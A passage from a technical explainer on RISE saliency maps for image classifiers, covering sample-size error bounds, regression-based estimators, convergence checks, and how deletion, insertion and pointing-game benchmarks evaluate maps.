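At p = 1/2, with a score between 0 and 1, the terms lie between −2 and 2, so R = 4. For all 49 cells of a 7 × 7 grid to be within 0.05 of their exact values with 95% confidence, it is enough that 49 times this chance is at most 0.05. This gives

N ≥ (16 / (2 × 0.05²)) × ln(2 × 49 / 0.05) ≈ 24,300

Subtracting 1/2 from every score puts the terms between −1 and 1, so R is 2 and N falls to about 6,100. At p = 0.1 or 0.9, the same guarantee requires about 187,000 masks, or 152,000 with the subtraction.

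For a fixed error, the required number of masks grows only logarithmically with the number of cells. Covering all 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image instead of 49 cells raises it from 24,300 to about 46,400. Fine grids can still need far more masks, because smaller cells may have smaller effects, and an error of 0.05 is useless if each cell's effect is 0.01.

Wang and Jia's bound for their estimator has the same form. At p = 1/2, on the order of (1/ε²) log(n/δ) runs are enough to bring the error for all n regions below ε, except with probability δ. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly because the group sizes are random. Wang and Jia therefore first show that both groups are very likely to be close to half the sample, and then apply the inequality to sums divided by exactly half the sample size. They also prove that no method can succeed in general with fewer than the order of 1/ε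 runs, so the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 1/ε.

These guarantees usually require more masks than necessary because they assume the worst possible scores. If the scores had the variance of the three-region example, a normal approximation would require about 1,800 masks for 49 cells instead of 6,100. *REPEAT* (2024) tightens the bound of an earlier method, *RELAX* (2021), which uses RISE-style masks to explain a network's internal representation of an image. *RELAX* assumes that the similarity it measures can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, while *REPEAT* uses the actual minimum and maximum. If all scores lay between 0.4 and 0.6, this would reduce the 6,100 masks to about 240. But the user sees only the range of the sampled scores, and an unsampled mask could have a score outside it.

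A useful map can also require more masks than an error bound implies. *FreqRISE* (2024), which masks frequencies in sound recordings, needed 10,000 masks for a set of spoken digits, although the theory behind *RELAX* suggested that 3,000 would give a low error. With fewer masks, it still found the relevant frequencies but did not remove the irrelevant ones.

### Regression estimators

Centring works because it subtracts a constant, whose Δ is known to be 0. One can also subtract an additive formula, whose Δ values are its coefficients. Then only the difference between the score and the formula adds noise.

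*Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) does this with an ordinary regression. It gives each region the value 1/2 if the mask keeps it and −1/2 if the mask hides it, then regresses the scores on all regions at once. With a random sample of masks, the coefficients estimate the Banzhaf values, and therefore Δ at p = 1/2.

In the three-region example, the best additive formula misses every score by 0.05, so the variance of each regression coefficient is about 4 × 0.05²/N = 0.01/N. Separate averages give a variance of 0.41/N for the wall. For the same precision, the regression needs about 1/41 as many masks for the wall and 1/5 as many for the face.

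Liu and colleagues compared three estimators on eight datasets of tables, with decision-tree models whose Banzhaf values they could compute exactly. Each estimator got 20 model runs per feature. Errors are the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared true values:

| Estimator | Median error across the eight datasets |
|---|---|
| Wang and Jia's averages | 0.037 to 0.055 |
| Switching one feature at a time in random surroundings | 0.002 to 0.017 |
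| Kernel Banzhaf | at most 0.0012 |

The first row is close to what theory predicts. For an additive score at p = 1/2, the variance of the score is a quarter of the sum of squared Δ values, so each region's estimate has a variance of roughly that sum divided by N. Adding up the variances over n regions gives a relative squared error of about n/N, which is 1/20 = 0.05 here. For 49 cells and 8,000 masks it is 0.006, so the typical error is about 8% of the typical size of the values.

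The second row is surprising because Wang and Jia's bounds, which cover the worst case, favour their own method by a factor of n. Switching one feature at a time has no error if the feature's effect doesn't depend on which other features are masked. On a fixed grid of 49 cells, this method is more accurate than separate averages if a cell's effect varies less than about a fifth as much as the score. It also gives irrelevant cells a value of exactly 0.

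Liu and colleagues found that adding the opposite of each mask improved Kernel Banzhaf. One likely reason is that their regression has no constant term. In a sample of opposite pairs, every region is visible exactly half the time, so a constant in the score can't affect the coefficients. Including a constant term in the regression also prevents this effect, and it allows masks with p other than 1/2.

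The error guarantee depends on γ, the squared error of the best fit divided by the squared size of the fitted part. In the three-region example, γ is 2.05, but almost all of this comes from the mean score. Subtracting the mean first reduces γ to 0.025.

Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, let the subtracted formula be more complex:

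1. Fit a simple model, linear or made of decision trees, to the recorded scores.
2. Compute that model's values exactly.
3. Estimate the values of what the model missed with the usual weighted sum, and add them.

If step 3 uses the same masks as step 1, the correction is too small, because a flexible model has already adapted to those masks. The solution is to split the masks into ten parts, fit the model on nine and correct it on the tenth, then repeat until each part has been used for the correction. This makes the estimate unbiased. Splitting improved the tree version in 90 of 112 comparisons but the linear version in only 53, so it is hardly necessary for a linear fit.

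With 40 runs per feature, the linear version estimated weighted Banzhaf values, with p from 0.5 to 0.9, with a mean relative squared error of 0.0001 to 0.0013. The tree version's error was 0.0001 to 0.0004, and older estimators had errors of about 0.05 or above. The comparison favors the tree version because the models being explained were also tree-based (random forests).

None of these papers tested a neural network on photographs, but the linear version should work with any fixed set of cells, such as superpixels or the tokens of a vision transformer. It does not suit standard RISE masks because their grid shifts, so every pixel would need its own coefficient, and 8,000 masks cannot determine 50,176 coefficients.

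### What the convergence experiments measured

Brunke and colleagues tested whether RISE maps converge. They made three maps of each image from independent sets of 32,768 masks, at p = 0.5 on a 7 × 7 grid, and measured the Euclidean distances between the maps. They counted an image as converged if the largest distance was below 2,000. Only 389 of 1,000 ImageNet photographs met this criterion.

The number of images that fail the threshold overstates the problem. The threshold was set at the peak of the histogram of distances for 1,000 images, then confirmed by eye to give good results. Many images will fall above that peak wherever it lies. If every map had been twice as precise, the peak would have moved to a distance of 1,000, and just as many images would have failed under the same rule.

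The number 2,000 implies that the maps were rescaled, probably to the usual image range of 0 to 255, because two maps of 50,176 pixels with values between 0 and 1 can be at most 224 apart. On the 0 to 255 range, 2,000 corresponds to a typical difference of 9 grey levels per pixel, or 3.5% of the range. Rescaling stretches faint and strong maps to the same range, so the test measures noise relative to each map's own contrast. That is sensible, but a map can fail the test because its contrast is low rather than because the estimate is poor.

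Their example of a failure fits this reading. A picture of several goldfish never came near the threshold at p = 0.5 but passed at p = 0.1, just before the masks ran out. They suggest that at p = 0.5 at least one fish is almost always visible, so the score is always high. The earlier example of five interchangeable regions behaves the same way. With 32,768 masks and the basic formula, the standard error for one region is 17% of its Δ at p = 0.5 and 3% at p = 0.1. Dividing by the actual counts reduces the error at p = 0.5 to 3% as well. Brunke and colleagues used the plain RISE formula, which is as noisy as the basic formula, so a better estimator would probably have let more of their images pass without any further runs.

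Koprolin and colleagues used a grid of 18 × 36 = 648 cells and measured the correlation between maps from independent sets of masks. It rose from about 0.06 with 32 masks to 0.68 with 1,024. If two maps have the same true values and each has a relative squared error of n/N, where n is the number of cells and N the number of masks, their correlation should be about N/(N+n). This formula gives 0.05 for 32 masks and 0.61 for 1,024, close to the measured values even though it leaves out the soft edges of the masks and any interactions between cells. By the same formula, a correlation of 0.95 would require about 12,300 masks on their grid but only about 930 on a 7 × 7 grid.

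They also report a "self-correlation" that rose from 0.30 to 1.00. This seems to be the correlation between each partial map and the final map from the same run. If so, it must end at 1.00 however noisy the final map is. A map that has stopped changing as masks are added may still be far from the exact map.

### Checking with two independent halves

The most useful check compares two maps, one made from the odd-numbered masks and one from the even-numbered masks. It needs no extra runs, only separate totals for the two halves. If the program draws masks in opposite pairs, both members of a pair should go in the same half. The final map is the average of the two maps, and the root mean square of half their difference, taken over all pixels, estimates the typical standard error of the final map.

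This number is in the same units as the score, so the user can compare it directly with the values of the features of interest. If it is 0.01, a spot with a value of 0.015 may well be noise. Halving this number requires four times as many masks.

The correlation r between the halves is a useful second number for comparing images. The correlation of the final map with the exact one is roughly √(2r/(1+r)). If r is 0.68, this is 0.90, so r considerably understates the quality of the final map.

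The masks can also be split into more than two sets. *REPEAT* makes several maps from smaller sets of masks and uses the spread of the maps as a measure of uncertainty. It uses few masks per map to make the maps more diverse, so part of the spread comes from the number of masks chosen.

### Common coding errors

Any coding error affects both halves, so they can agree even when the program is wrong. A better test is to replace the classifier with the formula from the three-region example. At p = 0.1, the program should return about 0.52 for the face, 0.12 for the body and 0 for the wall.

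If a program swaps p and q only in the weights, centring removes the constant shift this causes. Dividing by actual counts avoids the problem because that formula doesn't use p. But if the swap is in the mask generator, the masks hide the wrong share of the image, and no choice of weights can repair the map. Printing the average of the masks reveals this error. MC-RISE colour maps have less protection because a swap in their weights also changes the balance between painted and kept masks.

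Another error is to leave out the division by p. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* prints the RISE formula without it. The omission doesn't change how a plain map ranks pixels, but it gives wrong values if the user then debiases the map by subtracting the mean score and dividing by 1−p. At p = 1/2, the wall would get (0.225 − 0.45)/0.5 = −0.45 instead of 0.

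Software defaults can also leave debiasing off. In xaitk-saliency's *RISEScoring*, the debiasing parameter p1 defaults to 0. Subtracting 0 from the mask leaves it unchanged, so the default produces a map without debiasing. According to the documentation, users should pair p1 with the value of the same name in the mask generator, *RISEGrid*, and they have to set both.

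## Checking a map and reading its values

Maps computed from two halves of a sample can match closely and still describe the classifier badly, for instance because the replacement pixels disrupt its predictions. Researchers therefore also test maps against the classifier's behaviour or against objects that people have marked in the image. The usual tests are deletion, insertion and the pointing game. These tests use only the order of the pixels, so interpreting the values requires separate rules.

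### Deletion, insertion and the pointing game

*Deletion* removes pixels in order of their value in the map, highest first, and measures the area under the curve of the classifier's score against the share of pixels removed. If the map ranks the important pixels first, the score falls early and the area is small. *Insertion* starts from an image with little or no content and restores pixels in the same order, so a good map gives a large area.

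Suppose the three regions of the dog picture have equal areas. Deleting the face, then the body, then the wall takes the score from 0.9 to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Straight lines between these points enclose an area of 0.27. Other orders do worse on both tests:

| Order | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Face, body, wall | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Body, face, wall | 0.40 | 0.53 |
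| Wall, body, face | 0.67 | 0.27 |

Petsiuk and colleagues set deleted pixels to zero but start insertion from a blurred image. They argue that an oval patch of restored pixels on a plain canvas might look like a balloon. They don't use blur for deletion because a good classifier can often guess what a small blurred patch contained.

The two tests favor different evidence because deletion starts with a nearly complete image, like masking at a high p, and insertion starts with a nearly empty one, like masking at a low p. For example, an image might have four equal regions and a score that gains 0.5 if at least one of R₁ and R₂ is visible, and another 0.5 if S₁ and S₂ are both visible. The order S₁, R₁, R₂, S₂ has an area of 0.375 in both tests, which is the best possible for deletion and the worst for insertion. The order R₁, S₁, S₂, R₂ has an area of 0.625 in both, which is the best for insertion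 and the worst for deletion. No map can therefore be best on both tests here. At p = 1/2, Δ is 0.25 for all four regions.

The *pointing game* checks whether the map's highest-valued pixel lies inside a box that a person drew around the object. It tests whether the map agrees with a human view of where the object is. Petsiuk and colleagues note that if a classifier recognises cars partly by the road, a correct map may highlight the road, which the test counts as a miss.

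### RISE in 2018

On ImageNet, RISE came first in both tests for both networks that Petsiuk and colleagues tried:

| Method | ResNet50, deletion | ResNet50, insertion | VGG16, deletion | VGG16, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |

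For ResNet50, repeated runs of RISE differed by less than 0.001, so random variation between runs does not explain its lead. But some of the lead may come from using more samples, since RISE used 8,000 masks, LIME used 1,000 samples, and occlusion used the 441 positions of a 64-pixel square moved in steps of 8 pixels.

In the pointing game, RISE competed with methods that use the network's internals. On PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with marked objects, RISE scored 87.3% for VGG16, against 80.0% for the best rival, and 88.9% for ResNet50, against 90.6%. On the harder MSCOCO collection, it scored 50.7% against 49.6% for VGG16, and 55.6% against 58.4% for ResNet50.

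### RISE in 2026

Two benchmarks from 2026 include RISE, and neither repeats the clear win of 2018.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* compares RISE with a method suited to each network: Grad-CAM for three of them, and attention rollout, which combines a transformer's attention weights across layers, for ViT-Tiny. It used 198 maps of defects on semiconductor wafers and 200 photographs of defective products. RISE had 4,000 masks on an 8 × 8 grid with p = 0.5. The deletion scores were:

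| Network | Wafers, own method | Wafers, RISE | Products, own method | Products, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.486 | 0.091 | 0.413 | 0.886 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.130 | 0.671 | 0.938 |
| Swin-Tiny (transformer) | 0.432 | 0.096 | 0.509 | 0.709 |
| ViT-Tiny (transformer) | 0.221 | 0.093 | 0.770 | 0.656 |

RISE won easily on the wafers, where it also had the best insertion scores, but lost on the products for three of the four networks.

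One possible reason is that DenseNet121 treats the blank patches themselves as defects, a form of missingness bias. RISE's masked images would then nearly all get the same high score, and its map would be mostly noise. Some evidence for this is DenseNet121's insertion score with RISE on the products, which was 0.937, almost the same as its deletion score. The classifier was therefore nearly certain on average, whether the test removed the top pixels first or showed them first.

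The product photographs come with outlines of the real defects, so the benchmark also measured how well each map overlapped them. This reversed the deletion ranking for all four networks. RISE's maps overlapped the defects better for ResNet18, DenseNet121 and Swin-Tiny, but worse for ViT-Tiny.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* covers 13 methods and eight networks on ImageNet photographs. Its pointing game uses the tightest box around each object. These boxes are so large that a random point lands inside 61% of the time. The 2018 results don't include this random baseline.

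| Network | RISE | LIME | Occlusion | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Swin-B | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

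LIME matched or beat RISE on every network except EfficientViT-B1. On Swin-B and PVT-v2, RISE was only slightly better than a random point. RISE beat Grad-CAM on both EfficientViT networks, where Grad-CAM's assumptions about the network's internal layers do not hold.

Small gaps in this table may mean little. The paper states that it used 1,000 images throughout, but all 22 pointing scores for MobileViT-v2 and EfficientViT-B1 are multiples of 0.02, which would be expected with 50 images but very unlikely with 1,000. If these scores came from 50 images, the gap between 0.92 and 0.96 is a difference of two images.

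RISE ranked best for stability, the degree to which a map stays the same when the image changes slightly. Stability has limited value on its own, since a map that never changed would be perfectly stable. The benchmark's main test of faithfulness hid random sets of 224 pixels and correlated each set's total attribution with the change in the output. It found no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57), probably because 224 pixels are less than half a percent of the image. RISE took 0.67 seconds per map, compared with 0.03 for Grad-CAM, 1.5 for LIME and 11 for occlusion.

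The benchmark did not include the deletion or insertion tests, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the 2018 scores on them. Together, the two benchmarks support using RISE as a check on methods that depend on a network's architecture, but not treating it as the best method in general.

### What the tests miss

Debiasing preserves the order of the pixels, so these tests give the same result for plain and debiased maps made from the same masks. They therefore can't measure the benefit of debiasing, which is that it makes zero a meaningful value. Hatakeyama and colleagues showed this benefit only in pictures. One could test it by deleting only the pixels with negative values and checking that the model's score rises.

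Some benchmark software breaks this equivalence. *Does Explainability Transfer?* takes the absolute value of every map before scoring it. This doesn't change a plain RISE map of probabilities, which has no negative values. In a debiased map, however, a region at −0.3 would move ahead of one at 0.2, and deletion would begin by removing evidence *against* the class. A debiased map should therefore keep its signs in such a test.

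Debiasing also changes measures that use the pixel values themselves. One is sparseness, computed in the same benchmark, which is 0 if all pixels have equal values and approaches 1 if a few pixels account for nearly all of the total. In the three-region example at p = 1/2, the plain map has a sparseness of 0.11 and the debiased map 0.50. RISE scored only 0.02 to 0.04 in the benchmark, by far the lowest of the methods. The constant offset in plain maps may well be the cause, although according to the paper, every map was rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which should have removed the offset.

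The deletion test also favours maps made with the same replacement it uses. The earlier pixel of brightness 200 had a Δ of 0.400 with black as the replacement and −0.110 with white, so a map made with black ranks it high. If the test then deletes pixels by painting them white, removing this pixel raises the score, and a correct map looks wrong. Petsiuk and colleagues deleted pixels by setting them to zero, as RISE's masks do, which may have helped RISE. This can't explain RISE's lead in the insertion test, which started from a blurred image.

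In the industrial benchmark, the choice of fill changed which method ranked best. With deleted wafer pixels set to zero, attention rollout on ViT-Tiny had the best (lowest) score of the four networks' own methods, 0.221. With a blurred fill, it scored 0.693, nearly the worst, and Grad-CAM on ResNet18 came first with 0.559. The benchmark did not repeat the test for RISE. Zero is the natural fill for wafer maps, where it stands for empty background, but photographs have no such value. A map is more convincing if it scores well with two quite different fills than if it scores well only with the fill used to make it.

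Deletion scores also depend on the shape of the deleted region. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, found that deleting random pixels lowered VGG-16's scores faster than deleting the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. Random pixels are scattered, so deleting them disrupts the whole image, while Grad-CAM's top pixels form one solid patch. Deleting random pixels from *within* Grad-CAM's top region lowered the scores faster still, so both the location and the scattering had an effect. RISE maps are smooth, so deleting their top pixels also removes solid patches. The top pixels of a plain gradient map are scattered, so it can beat RISE on deletion without being a better explanation. Deleting whole grid cells for every method would make the comparison fairer.

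Wang and Wang also criticize the pointing game. They trained a simple linear classifier, for which the exact contribution of each pixel is known, on handwritten digits. Its pointing score was 100%. They then changed one weight per class so that the top left corner added the same large amount to every class's score. The predictions and the accuracy of 79.5% stayed the same, but the pointing score fell to 0%.

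This example depends on mapping a logit rather than a probability. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a map of the probability would give the corner 0 and the pointing score would not drop sharply. The broader objection still holds, because a pointing score depends on both the quality of the map and the behavior of the classifier.

To test whether a map depends on the network's weights, the user replaces the weights with random ones and makes the map again. Some gradient-based maps fail this test, which needs no boxes or deletions. Sarpong and Commey list no published result of it for RISE. The two maps should share one colour scale, because if the random network's score barely responds to the masks, its Δ values will be close to 0, but rescaling them would still produce a vivid heat map.

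### Colour-aware deletion

Ordinary deletion uses a single fill, so it can't test the colour maps of MC-RISE. Hatakeyama and colleagues therefore introduced *colour-aware deletion*. It finds the lowest of the K colour values at each pixel, which marks the colour expected to lower the score most. It then paints each pixel in that colour, starting with the pixel whose lowest value is smallest and working upwards. As in ordinary deletion, a smaller area under the score curve is better.

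| Images and network | LIME | RISE | MC-RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs, VGG-16 | 0.132 | 0.066 | 0.027 |
| Road signs, ResNet50 | 0.129 | 0.063 | 0.020 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 0.115 | 0.105 | 0.098 |

MC-RISE scored best in every comparison, by a wide margin on road signs. Hatakeyama and colleagues conclude that it finds the important pixels effectively. The comparison is uneven, though, because MC-RISE supplies both the order in which pixels are replaced and the colours that replace them. LIME and RISE supply only the order, and Hatakeyama and colleagues do not state what colour they used for those methods. The ImageNet scores for LIME and RISE are close to those from 2018 (0.122 and 0.108), which suggests a single constant colour.

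The paint color alone can determine the result of the test. In the earlier example with one relevant region, the score was 0.9 with the region visible, 0.8 with it painted red and 0.1 with it painted blue. Suppose RISE and MC-RISE both rank this region first. If the test paints it red for RISE and blue for MC-RISE, the score falls to 0.8 for RISE and 0.1 for MC-RISE, although both maps located the region equally well.

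Two further runs would separate the effect of location from that of colour. One would delete pixels in MC-RISE's order with the same fill as the other methods, and the other would delete them in RISE's order with MC-RISE's chosen colours. Without these runs, the table shows that MC-RISE finds colours that lower the score, which is useful to know for road signs, but not that it locates important pixels better than RISE. On ImageNet, where colour seems to matter less, the choice among five colours lowered the area by only 0.007.

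### Reading sign and size

With hard-edged, independent masks, a Δ of 0.60 for the dog's face means that the probability of "dog" is on average 0.60 higher when the face is visible than when the replacement covers it. The average is over the random masking of the rest of the picture.

A region can have a negative value even if it looks like the class. The mastiff's face had a negative value at high p because it raised the score for "pug" even more. MC-RISE maps use the opposite signs.

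The size of a map value is in the units of the score, so 0.1 on a probability map doesn't mean the same as 0.1 on a logit map. Sizes can be compared between two maps only if both use the same score, p, replacement and grid. RISE's soft masks also blur the map, so a helpful detail and a harmful one right beside it can partly cancel.

### Reading a value near zero

A value near zero can mean that the region doesn't matter, that its effect is too small for the sample to detect, or that its effects cancel out.

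Sampling error is the easiest kind of error to judge. Among 49 irrelevant cells, two or three will lie more than two standard errors from zero by chance. A threshold of about 3.3 standard errors reduces the risk that any of the 49 will exceed it to 5%. If the standard error is 0.01, a lone cell at 0.025 is not evidence of relevance, but a cell at 0.04 probably is.

Cancellation is harder to spot. Suppose a region L of the dog picture shows a lead. The lead supports "dog" when the body is visible, but on its own it looks like a rope:

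| | L hidden | L visible | Effect of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body visible | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Body hidden | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

At p = 1/2, the mask shows the body half the time. The lead, L, raises the score when the body is visible and lowers it by the same amount when the body is hidden, so its Δ is exactly 0. Using more masks makes the estimate more precise but doesn't change Δ. Yet hiding the lead in the original photograph lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.5.

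That one extra run of the classifier is the simplest check on any region where the conclusion depends on a value of zero. Maps at a lower and a higher p would also reveal the lead, whose value is −0.15 at p = 0.25 and 0.15 at p = 0.75.

The recorded scores can show, without any new runs, that a region matters even when its average effect is zero. The score is always 0.5 when the mask hides L and either 0.8 or 0.2 when the mask shows it, so the average is the same but the spread is much larger. At least under independent masks, a region that changes the spread is relevant to the score. A region that leaves the spread unchanged may still be relevant. In the earlier example of a score that is 1 when exactly one of two regions is visible, each region leaves both the average and the spread unchanged at p = 1/2. Splitting the masks by whether they show the other region reveals effects of +1 and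 −1, but the user has to know which region to split by.

### Why the values need not add up

The Δ values need not sum to the total change in the score, because each is a separate average over backgrounds. In the example of five interchangeable regions, their sum was smaller than the total change.

The sum can also be too large. Suppose the score is 1 if at least two of an image's three regions are visible, and 0 otherwise. Revealing a region changes the score only when exactly one of the other two is visible, which happens half the time at p = 1/2. Each region's value is therefore 1/2, and the three values add up to 1.5, although the score rises by only 1 between the fully masked image and the original.

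A claim such as "the face accounts for two thirds of the prediction" therefore requires Shapley values. Rescaling Δ values until they add up would not generally produce Shapley values, and the rescaled values would no longer be average effects.

### What to report with a map

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies. They regard an attribution's dependence on the replacement as a failure only if the researcher hides the choice or presents the result as the only correct one. For random masking, most of their items come down to these entries:

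| Report | Details that are easy to omit |
|---|---|
| Score | The class, and whether the score is a probability, a logit or a difference of logits |
| p | Whether it is the chance of keeping or of hiding a pixel |
| Replacement | Whether it goes in before or after preprocessing; for blur, the standard deviation and filter size |
| Colours | The RGB values and how often each one occurs |
| Grid | The number of cells, soft or hard edges, and the range of the random shift |
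| Masks | Their number, the random seed and the estimator |
| Sampling error | The typical standard error, in the units of the score |
| Display | The scale with its zero marked, and any clipping, rescaling or absolute values |

The mean score over all masks and the score of the unmasked image are worth adding. The mean score lets a reader convert between the plain and debiased maps.

All of this fits into a caption: "Debiased RISE map of the softmax probability of 'dog' for ResNet-50, computed from 8,000 masks with seed 0 and keep probability 0.5. The masks use a 7 × 7 grid with bilinear edges and random shifts of up to one cell. Hidden pixels take the average training colour. Values are regression slopes with a typical standard error of 0.01, shown without rescaling. The mean score is 0.45, and the unmasked score is 0.90."
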